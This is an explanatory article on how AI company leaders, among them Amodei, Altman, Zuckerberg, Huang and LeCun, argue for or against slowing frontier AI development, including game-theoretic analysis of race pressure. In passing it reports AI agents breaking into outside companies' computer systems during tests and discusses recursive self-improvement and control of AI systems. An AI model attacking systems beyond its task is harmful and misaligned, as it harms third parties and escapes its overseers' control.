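# AI company leaders who reject slowing down, with or without rivals

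## What the leaders were asked, and the range of their answers

A small number of companies and laboratories, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX in the United States, and several laboratories in China. Researchers began calling for a slowdown in 2023, followed by employees of these companies and, in 2026, by some of the companies' heads. In a slowdown, developers deliberately advance AI capabilities at a slower rate, by anything from delaying one training run to pausing completely.

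Most of the leaders who favor a slowdown do so on the condition that their rivals slow down too. Some heads of AI companies, and others with influence in the industry, do not want a slowdown at all, for reasons that would still apply if they had no rivals. This difference matters for proposals to consolidate the competing frontier developers into one or a few, through a merger, a joint project or the defeat of the others. Many people expect consolidation to bring more caution because it would reduce the competitive pressure to move fast, but whether it would depends partly on which kind of leader ends up in charge.

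### Race pressure and the safety cost

A safety cost is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. Researchers often use a narrower term, the alignment tax, for what a developer gives up to make a system's goals and behavior match what it intends. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that it described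 the decision as a competitive disadvantage.

Race pressure is the push to cut safety work or move faster because a rival might otherwise get ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that the commercial race would keep intensifying and make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", the risks from AI systems that act on their own (quoted in Lockwood). Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with him on this point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he calls the present race for market share and investors' cash a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

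Delaying a model's release for safety testing involves two kinds of loss, which public discussion usually treats as one. The relative loss is the customers a company loses to a competitor that releases a model during the testing. The absolute loss occurs even if nobody else is building anything. A six-week delay means six weeks without the new model's revenue and a six-week wait for whatever good it would have done. A company without rivals faces only the absolute loss, so how much caution to expect from such a company depends on how large each loss is. The companies do not publish figures that would separate the two.

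Journalists often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies and described them as unable to risk slowing down alone. The label does not quite fit what the leaders themselves claim, as a simple example with two companies shows. Each company can be careful or fast. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, a company should go fast even when it knows its rival will be careful, since 4 is more than 3. A promise to slow down if others do would be worthless unless somebody could enforce it.

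The best choices change if the fast company gets only 2 when the other is careful, perhaps because an accident caused by its haste would hurt it too. Being careful is then the best reply to a careful rival, and being fast is still the best reply to a fast one. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. A leader who sincerely says "I would slow down if the others did" is claiming to be in this second situation, where the companies mostly need good evidence about one another's conduct. Neither version covers a company with no rivals. What that company would do depends on how it weighs its gains from speed against its estimate of the danger, and its behavior toward a rival doesn't determine that.

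### From the 2023 letter to the essays of November 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that became the first widely noticed request for a slowdown. Its signatories called on all laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general, only for a step back from a race toward ever larger and less predictable models. They were already asking for a coordinated slowdown, one that several companies or countries undertake together, but no such pause followed.

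In January 2026, around the World Economic Forum in Davos, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought so. On a panel with Hassabis that month, Amodei said he would also prefer a slower timetable, but named geopolitical adversaries as the obstacle. He suggested that if the United States kept advanced chips from China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work that out. He was more pessimistic in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month. He argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

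By June the companies were discussing a slowdown in official documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic favored having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. OpenAI, in a report published a day earlier, instead emphasized that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may therefore need a way to buy time. But they said that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*),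 and that the tools for setting a common pace do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those technical and governance tools.

The Decoder said the signatories were asking for the ability to brake if needed, and added that they did not agree among themselves. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". He said the companies wanted the option, with third-party support when the time came. Nolan also cites experts who explained why the request went to the government. A company that slowed by itself would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, they said, so the laboratories wanted a neutral body to verify that everyone was slowing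 at once.

On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, captured a list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison cites a later count of 1,324. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also names Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann. These people signed as employees, and their signatures do not bind their companies. The clearest example is Zhao, who works for Mark Zuckerberg, who does not share the call for a joint slowdown.

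Pachocki went further in early September, writing in a post titled "An Alien Mind" that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He also expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026).

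Amodei's own call came on 12 September, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing course. AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, because of recursive self-improvement, that is, AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. And OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He proposed three steps:

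1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of agreement are legally difficult and need government support.
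3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but the second and third steps need partners by definition. Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean halting training or technical progress, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

Musk, Hassabis and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, all wrote on social media that they agreed on the need for a slower pace, Isaac (2026) reported the same day in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. That is a looser commitment than accepting the three steps. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards and also listed building an automated AI researcher as part of the first of the company's three main goals. The two are compatible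 if the standards come first and hold the automated researcher back when necessary, but a "slower" pace can evidently still be quite fast. By October, Altman was taking employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to get all the developers to agree on one.

Two more essays appeared on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law based on five principles. Developers would assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming total, and would pace the frontier as a whole. He also announced voluntary steps, including the six-week delay and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve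 later ones. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They did not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would show that its safeguards are adequate.

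### Three kinds of answer

The leaders' positions fall into three groups, though a person can move between them.

Conditional willingness means saying that one would slow down if rivals did too. Hassabis's reply at Davos is the clearest example. Amodei takes the same view in his September essay, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Altman and Brockman also argue that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and that common rules would prevent this. Their positions differ, however. Hassabis was answering a question about a pause, while Amodei wants a slower pace and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI proposes a set of thresholds, and how much they would slow anyone depends on where they are set.

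Leaders who reject coordination think that each company should set its own pace and may pause on its own, but that no joint slowdown is needed. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, hold versions of this view. Someone who holds it can be quite cautious about a particular model, but thinks that this caution shouldn't depend on an agreement with competitors.

Those in the third group reject slowing development on safety grounds, by anyone, whether or not there are rivals. Their reasons differ. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the feared dangers are imaginary or distant. Some heads of Chinese laboratories put development first. Accelerationists believe delay does harm, because faster technological progress is good in itself or saves more than it endangers. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration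 of AI will cost lives", an argument that, if correct, applies even to a developer with no rivals.

A leader who says he would slow down on some condition gives up little until that condition is met. The offer also suits a company that is ahead, since a slowdown that binds everyone equally tends to keep it ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to pace it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may still be sincere, but we cannot tell from his words alone whether he is in the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game of the example above. Delays that a company accepts while its rivals keep going are better evidence. Anthropic's six weeks and OpenAI's pause are both examples, though short ones.

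### Slowing with others and slowing alone

A yes to "Would you slow down if the others did?" doesn't imply a yes to "Would you slow down if there were no others?" Nobody is about to overtake the company in either case, but in a coordinated slowdown other people have a reason to watch it. Competitors want to know whether it is cheating, and under Amodei's plan evaluators inside the company can report what they find. A sole developer has no agreement to break and no competitors checking on it, so it would need some other source of discipline, such as a law or its own convictions.

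The inference can also fail in the opposite direction. A leader may reject a coordinated slowdown because they expect others to cheat, but still be glad to slow down if they had no rivals. Amodei's position in January was of this kind, at least regarding China. He objected to a general slowdown on the grounds that authoritarian states would keep going. In such cases, a no to the first question reflects a judgment about enforcement and is little evidence of what the leader would do without rivals.

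Interviewers have almost never asked the second question. The question to Hassabis was about a scenario in which every other company and country still existed and had agreed to pause. In September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis were responding to an essay about a field with many competitors, and the essays of 30 November propose rules for several developers to follow. Amodei's remark about himself and Hassabis comes somewhat closer to addressing the second question, because he imagined a field with most of the competition gone. But he raised that scenario himself, and it still involved two leaders reaching an understanding.

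In the few remaining statements, a leader gave a reason that does not mention rivals. One is in Amodei's November essay, which gives three grounds for continuing to build AI: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He adds, about the last, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a promise to stop whatever others do, though Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition had been met. If there were no rivals, only the first ground would disappear, and the other two would still favor going on, at some speed.

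*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a similar declaration by Altman and Brockman, that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future by building it. The sentence does not mention competitors, though they went on to urge every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Elsewhere in their post they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, citing scientific discovery, treatments for disease and national security. They also praise competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. So OpenAI's leaders do not present the absence of rivals as something to hope for, and most of their reasons for building would still apply without rivals.

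The companies that complain of competitive pressure are partly responsible for it. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt a successful company's good practices because recruits and customers demand them. He concedes that this works best when the company setting the example is in the lead, and that its being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this concession damaging because Anthropic, by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety, induces others to race as well. Mowshowitz also thinks the standard at the "top" is still woefully inadequate, which makes this a poor bargain. On this view, a company's speed is partly its own choice, and one cannot assume that it would naturally slow to a cautious pace if its rivals were gone.

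Amodei's change of mind is perhaps the best evidence on what matters besides rivals. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, and he compares the exercise to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That objection would have applied even to a company with no rivals. By September 2026 he wanted a slowdown, although the field was as crowded as before. By his account, what had changed was the speed of progress, the behavior of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and how much researchers could now learn from a year or two of delay.

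## Each company should set its own pace: Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, posted on X a short list of arguments for letting each laboratory choose its own speed (Zuckerberg 2026). The post looks like a reply to Amodei, though it does not name him or Anthropic. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued against a slowdown the same day at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Both men think a company should hold back a system it considers unsafe, whether or not its competitors do the same.

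### Zuckerberg's argument from incentives

Zuckerberg claims that every laboratory has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at the pace that safe training requires. Altman, at least, accepts the responsibility. At Dreamforce he said that talk of slowing down only if rivals do is dangerous, according to 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese report on the event. The disagreement is over whether a company that accepts this responsibility has enough reason and freedom to act on it alone.

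Zuckerberg thinks customers give AI labs much of their reason to work on alignment. He expects users to reject agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for them, if the agents don't do what they're asked. He also argues that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that most distinguish one model from another, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". This is his reply to people who favor a slowdown, who often say that alignment lags behind capabilities and needs time to catch up.

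He adds that laboratories face significant liability if their models cause harm. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers, according to the Reuters report *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

In both of the two-company examples above, a company that is careful while its rival is fast gets 0. Zuckerberg in effect proposes different payoffs. Suppose that each company still gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are fast, but a company that is careful alone wins the customers and gets 4, while the fast one gets 0. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does, since it gives 3 instead of 0 if the rival is careful and 4 instead of 1 if the rival is fast. Game theorists call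 this a harmony game. If Zuckerberg is right about the payoffs, the companies don't need to coordinate. His dispute with Amodei is therefore largely a factual one about what happens to a company that is careful while others are fast.

Zuckerberg repeated his position on 18 September in an NBC News interview with Joanna Stern, *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview* (Stern, 2026). He said "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination", and that a laboratory that sees problems should take whatever time it needs internally. Stern summarised his view as being that every AI company can police itself. He also said that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" and complained of rhetoric "filled with doom". He wanted developers to concentrate on systems that understand what users want and treat that knowledge with discretion, rather than on catastrophic scenarios.

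Zuckerberg's post overlaps with Amodei's proposals on one point, independent evaluators. He calls using them good industry practice and says that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, already does so in several areas. Amodei's plan for evaluators inside each company goes much further. Zuckerberg also asks for a larger and more diverse group of evaluators. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, reads this as a tacit criticism of Anthropic, which critics accuse of wanting to use evaluators it has close links with.

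### The delay of Muse

Zuckerberg mainly cites Meta's own conduct as evidence that a company will act without an agreement. Meta delayed Muse, a personal AI agent, "for several months to focus on safety and security" before launching it in early September 2026. He stressed that Meta had not first asked anyone else to wait, and described the delay as ordinary work that was right "for people and for us".

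Meta lost time while its rivals carried on, as Anthropic did during its six-week delay, and Meta's delay appears to have been longer. But Meta delayed shipping a product, whereas Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining. Zuckerberg did not say that Meta had stopped or postponed training any model during those months, and a company can hold back an agent while its researchers go on building the next one. In that case, capabilities would have advanced just as fast.

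Zuckerberg also did not say what Meta had found wrong, or what it would have done if the problem had taken two years to fix. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, treats the post largely as advertising for Muse, which Meta had launched the week before. That does not make the delay less real, but the only account of its length and purpose comes from a chief executive who was recommending the product.

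The delay fits his argument about customers well, because that argument is strongest for systems like Muse. People would give Muse access to their personal affairs and would notice if it disobeyed them. They are much less able to judge a model that a laboratory uses only internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the question of selling them came up.

### Why Zuckerberg doubts that more time would help

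The post ends by calling "the right balance of power" the key to a good future. Zuckerberg had explained the phrase five weeks earlier in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August. The essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

In the essay he rejects what he calls the conventional view, that with enough time researchers could perfect the technology and produce a single benevolent superintelligence. He argues that people want incompatible things, so any single system would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. He therefore proposes relying on competition between many systems for safety. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when in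 the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent system could break into almost any computer system, but distributing the technology widely would let everyone strengthen their defenses.

This is a reason to doubt the value of a slowdown even if no rival would pull ahead. If the problem is conflict between people's values, another year of research will not remove it. But most people who ask for more time want it for monitoring AI systems, securing them and keeping them under control, which is less ambitious than building a superintelligence that everyone would find benevolent. Researchers can make progress on those tasks without settling what the best life is. For example, almost everyone, whatever their values, would consider it a failure if an AI agent broke into an outside company's computers during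 a test.

The analogy with lawyers also fits some dangers better than others, because it assumes that defense keeps up with attack when both sides have the same tools. Zuckerberg is less confident about biological and chemical weapons, where he says there are few precedents to show how likely the danger is. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control physical materials and approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". Someone who wants to slow down in advance would object that the first harmful example could be very bad.

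His theory also leads him to see some forms of caution as dangerous. The most dangerous scenario, he writes, would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even in the name of responsibility and safety, because no other system could then check theirs. A developer that withheld a finished model for years as a precaution would fit that description. He presumably accepts the months for which Meta held back Muse because the company always meant to release it, but he does not say how long a delay can last before it becomes dangerous.

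### Self-improving systems and the majority of computing power

In the September post, Zuckerberg says one of the best ways to develop AI safely is to devote the "significant majority" of computing power to people's needs rather than to a race for recursive self-improvement. He adds that Meta has made this commitment and that other laboratories can too. *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, summarized this as a call to prioritize safe models over systems that improve themselves.

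In the August essay, Zuckerberg makes clear that Meta intends to do both, and he describes a dilemma. Once AI systems can improve themselves, a laboratory that does not devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. But a self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and could then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined. His solution is to build so much capacity that laboratories can devote enough to self-improvement "to remain competitive" and still leave a large majority for people's own goals.

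A promise to devote a fixed share of computing power to users does not limit the speed of self-improvement. Suppose a company devotes 70 percent of its computing power to its users and 30 percent to self-improvement. If its total capacity triples, the amount for self-improvement also triples, and the company has still kept its promise.

On Zuckerberg's own figure, even a small share could upset the balance of power. If a share *x* of the world's computing power runs a system a hundred times as efficient as all the others, it equals everyone else combined when 100*x* = 1 − *x*, so *x* = 1/101, or about 1 percent. A laboratory could stay far below half of its own capacity and still pass that point. This assumes that nobody else obtains the same improvement. Zuckerberg can answer that others soon would, since he writes that competitors copy AI innovations within months, but his safeguard then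 depends on competitors being close enough behind to copy in time.

Customers provide little help with this problem. By Zuckerberg's definition, an AI system engaged in recursive self-improvement directs and advances its own goals. He does not think this is harmful in itself as long as people hold the greater power, but he wants all labs to watch such systems carefully and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behavior. So in August he allowed for coordination in at least one case. His September remarks are consistent with this if he thinks that case has not arisen, but he has not said what sign would be enough or who would have to see it.

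### Meta's earlier line

Zuckerberg has favored spreading AI widely since before the debate about pacing began. In a 2024 blog post, he argued that open source was necessary for a positive AI future because it would give more people access and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta had released many of its Llama models with open weights, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Fortune (2025), which quotes the post, notes that many people dispute whether Llama meets the strict definition of open source.

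Zuckerberg's July 2025 text on "personal superintelligence" shifted the emphasis from the models to the people who would direct them. Madhyamam Online's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines vision for AI ‘personal superintelligence’* quotes its central idea, "putting this power in people's hands" to pursue what they value in their own lives. He warned that AI could become a force focused on replacing large parts of society. His argument about power was the same by August 2026, but he wrote then that Meta would "resume" releasing some open-source models, which implies that it had stopped for a while.

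Unlike Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who sees powerful AI as a distant prospect, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years. He lists keeping humanity in control of it among his concerns. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief also said that superintelligence was coming and that the next year would be critical, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). So Meta's opposition to a joint slowdown no longer depends on thinking that AI will stay weak.

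Not everyone at Meta shares Zuckerberg's view of coordination. Shengjia Zhao, the company's chief scientist, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July. akrolsmir lists Dawn Song among the people who added comments to it, and gives a later total of 1,386 signatories. Chow (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* that Song had recently become Meta's vice president for AI research.

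The statement does not ask for a slowdown, so a person could sign it and still agree with Zuckerberg that none is needed now. But the signatories think competitive pressure makes it hard for a company to act alone, while Zuckerberg says each laboratory already has "the ability to take its own actions". Zhao, the scientist in charge of Meta's research, signed weeks before Zuckerberg published his essay, so he was not protesting against it. He did endorse a description of the industry that his chief executive later contradicted.

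### Huang and the "false choice"

Huang spoke at Dreamforce on 15 September, after Amodei had argued for a slower pace in the same keynote. Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff interviewed both men. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," Huang said, according to *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Huang was answering a question about the dispute over the pace and safety of AI, according to Newtalk新聞's *AI發展太快？* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency. He replied that safety is vital but is "an engineering problem". He said the industry has to build its test environments safely and test its products, and a company that lacks confidence in a product should fix it before releasing it. Otherwise, he said, companies should "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't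 need an industry-wide slowdown*. Huang called the choice between speed and safe products a false one and said a company could definitely have both.

Taken literally, Huang's last claim does not fit well with the first part of his advice. A company that holds back a product to make it safe gives up some speed, at least for a time. Meta lost several months with Muse. The claim is more plausible if he means that safety work is a normal part of making a good product, as testing the brakes is a normal part of making a car, and that a company which does it properly can still move quickly overall. On this reading, safety work still takes time, but a competent company would spend that time anyway.

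Huang thinks a company should release a product only when it is confident in it, so a company that has found no fault but is still unsure would have to wait. But the company alone decides whether it is sure. Amodei wants outsiders to check that judgment. According to 虎嗅网, Huang instead relies on markets and existing product liability law to punish a company that is wrongly confident. The comparison with ordinary products is least convincing where engineers do not yet have a reliable test. A carmaker can measure a car's stopping distance, but Pachocki complained in September that no laboratory had solved the monitoring of its models well enough.

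Huang made a broader statement a day earlier, at the All-In summit in Los Angeles. President Trump phoned him on stage, and Huang put the call on speakerphone. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), Trump called the concern about AI a hoax and said that a slowdown would only benefit China. According to a TechCrunch headline that Slashdot links to, Huang told Trump that they would not let an AI slowdown happen. This goes further than calling a joint slowdown unnecessary, and puts Huang closer than Zuckerberg to those who reject any slowdown. However, it was Trump who made the argument about China. Huang based his answer at Dreamforce on engineering, markets and the law.

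### What each company sells

Nvidia sells the processors on which AI companies train and run their models, so a fall in demand would hurt it directly. Benioff described its customers as a small group building on an enormous scale, in The News International's *Salesforce CEO calls Nvidia ‘exquisite’ as AI race heats up* (2026). 虎嗅网's report asks how the biggest winner of the boom could tolerate customers using up chips more slowly, and notes that Huang sees no upper limit on investment in computing infrastructure.

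Huang has an obvious financial interest in opposing a slowdown, but slower frontier development would not necessarily reduce chip sales. At Dreamforce, Amodei estimated that companies are using only 5 or 10 percent of the possible value of existing AI. If he is right, demand for chips to run current models could grow for years even if nobody trained a better one. Nvidia would be more threatened if governments enforced a slowdown by limiting computing power, which they could do most easily by controlling chips.

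Meta's interests are less clear. Barmann says Meta is trying to catch up, which would give it a reason to oppose a joint slowdown. This is the reverse of the suspicion Karpf voiced about Anthropic. The advertising trade site PPC Land notes that advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for the computing power Zuckerberg describes. A company with that income can more easily delay an AI product for several months than one that depends on selling access to its models. Zuckerberg may therefore underestimate how hard it is for others to do what Meta did.

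By October Meta's refusal mattered more. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, wrote that coordination fails if one party does not comply, and called Zuckerberg an "AI accelerationist". A single company at the frontier can undermine a voluntary agreement, because the others cannot count on it to comply. The label is less accurate. Zuckerberg believes faster science is the long-term answer to the risks science creates, which is an accelerationist idea. But he also cited the postponement of Muse as a point in his company's favor, which someone who thought every delay was harmful would be unlikely to do.

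### How much the two men reject

Zuckerberg and Huang both reject a joint pace for the industry, but neither rules out a pause by a single company. Huang wants no new laws, while Zuckerberg calls government policy "necessary to ensure a positive future", although many of his proposals would speed up AI development. He wants laboratories to give the government partly trained versions of new models so that it can prepare its defenses early, and he presents this as an alternative to delaying releases.

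Zuckerberg also accepts that a chief executive should not decide alone. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He encourages other companies to do the same and thinks an industry-wide version of the process would be useful. Companies would then be coordinating on the conditions for releasing models, but not on the speed of development.

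In one passage of the August essay, Zuckerberg comes close to expressing a conditional willingness to slow down. He warns that any policy that delays American releases, even by a month, could let foreign models race ahead. But he also writes that American labs may sometimes extend their lead by more than a few months, and that taking more time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions" in such cases. This makes the right amount of caution depend on how close the competition is, so his position is less independent of foreign rivals than his September remarks suggest.

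### The same reasons without competitors

Both men were discussing an industry with many competitors, so we have to infer from their reasons what they would do if they had none. Zuckerberg's point about liability would still hold, since people can sue a monopolist. His point about customers would be much weaker, because users who distrusted the only available agent could do without it but could not switch to a better one, and a lab that neglected alignment would not fall behind any rivals.

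Some of Zuckerberg's reasons for speed would disappear too. He wants Meta to invest in recursive self-improvement to remain competitive, and he fears that delay could end the United States' lead. A developer with no rivals anywhere would have neither worry and would have the long lead that he says may make extra time worthwhile. On these premises, it should be willing to train new systems more slowly than Meta does now.

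Without rivals, Zuckerberg would probably be in less of a hurry to train models but more of a hurry to release them. He would probably see a sole developer as the danger he has been warning about, because no other laboratory's models could check its own. His remedy for concentrated power is to distribute it, so he would have a strong reason to release the developer's models quickly and as widely as possible. If he came to doubt the safety of a finished model, his worry about concentrated power would conflict with the caution he showed with Muse.

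Huang's rule is that a company should fix what it does not trust and otherwise go as fast as it can. The rule does not mention rivals, and it would be the same without them. Zuckerberg gave a reason for speed that depends on having rivals, but Huang gave no such reason at Dreamforce. However, Huang supplies chips to AI developers rather than running one. If only one developer remained, it could bargain much harder over chip prices than several competing buyers can, so he has a commercial reason to want many developers, whatever he believes about safety.

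## The danger is imaginary or distant: Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun rejects a slowdown because he does not believe in the danger its advocates want time to prepare for. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for developing deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which today's AI relies. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks.

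LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. That November, Fortune (2025) reported that he was seeking money for a startup to build "world models", systems that learn how the world works from video and spatial data as well as text. He had said they might take about a decade to mature. He is now executive chairman of that company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Kitson (2026) reports in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that it raised €1 billion in a single day. AMI Labs is not trying to build the largest language model, so it is not one of the frontier developers that a slowdown would affect first.

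### From the 2023 letter to the posts of November 2026

In April 2023, LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, argued in an online discussion against the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had proposed a few weeks earlier. By June he was calling an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

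Few of LeCun's remarks in 2026 were about pace. In Paris in June he attacked a US decision to keep foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5. The Fortune interview of 1 October was mostly about extinction, the summer's rogue agents and the people who worry about them. The closest he came to answering Amodei's call was at a press event on industrial AI in Seoul on 12 October. He said there that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. The Korean outlet iNews24 presented his remarks as a rebuttal of the case for a slower pace. On 22 November he attacked Amodei again, this time over open-weight models. LeCun has said much more about whether the danger is real, but his view that it is imaginary or distant leaves him little reason to support slowing down.

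### What language models lack

LeCun's main reason is technical. A large language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and it can give every possible next word a probability because the list of words is finite. Video is much harder to predict this way. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and no system can usefully assign a probability to every possible next frame of a real film. Researchers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, but LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, that this does not work very well.

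LeCun thinks a system should instead learn a simplified description of what it observes, leaving out details that nobody could predict, and make its predictions within that description. Physicists do this when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following any single molecule. His method for training such systems is called joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

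With actions added, the result is a world model. Given the state of the world *s* at time *t* and a possible action *a*, it predicts the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). A system with this model can predict the effects of actions before taking them and search for a sequence that leads to its goal, even in a situation it has never faced. LeCun says a pure language model doesn't search this way. Some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, which he calls a very primitive version of such a search.

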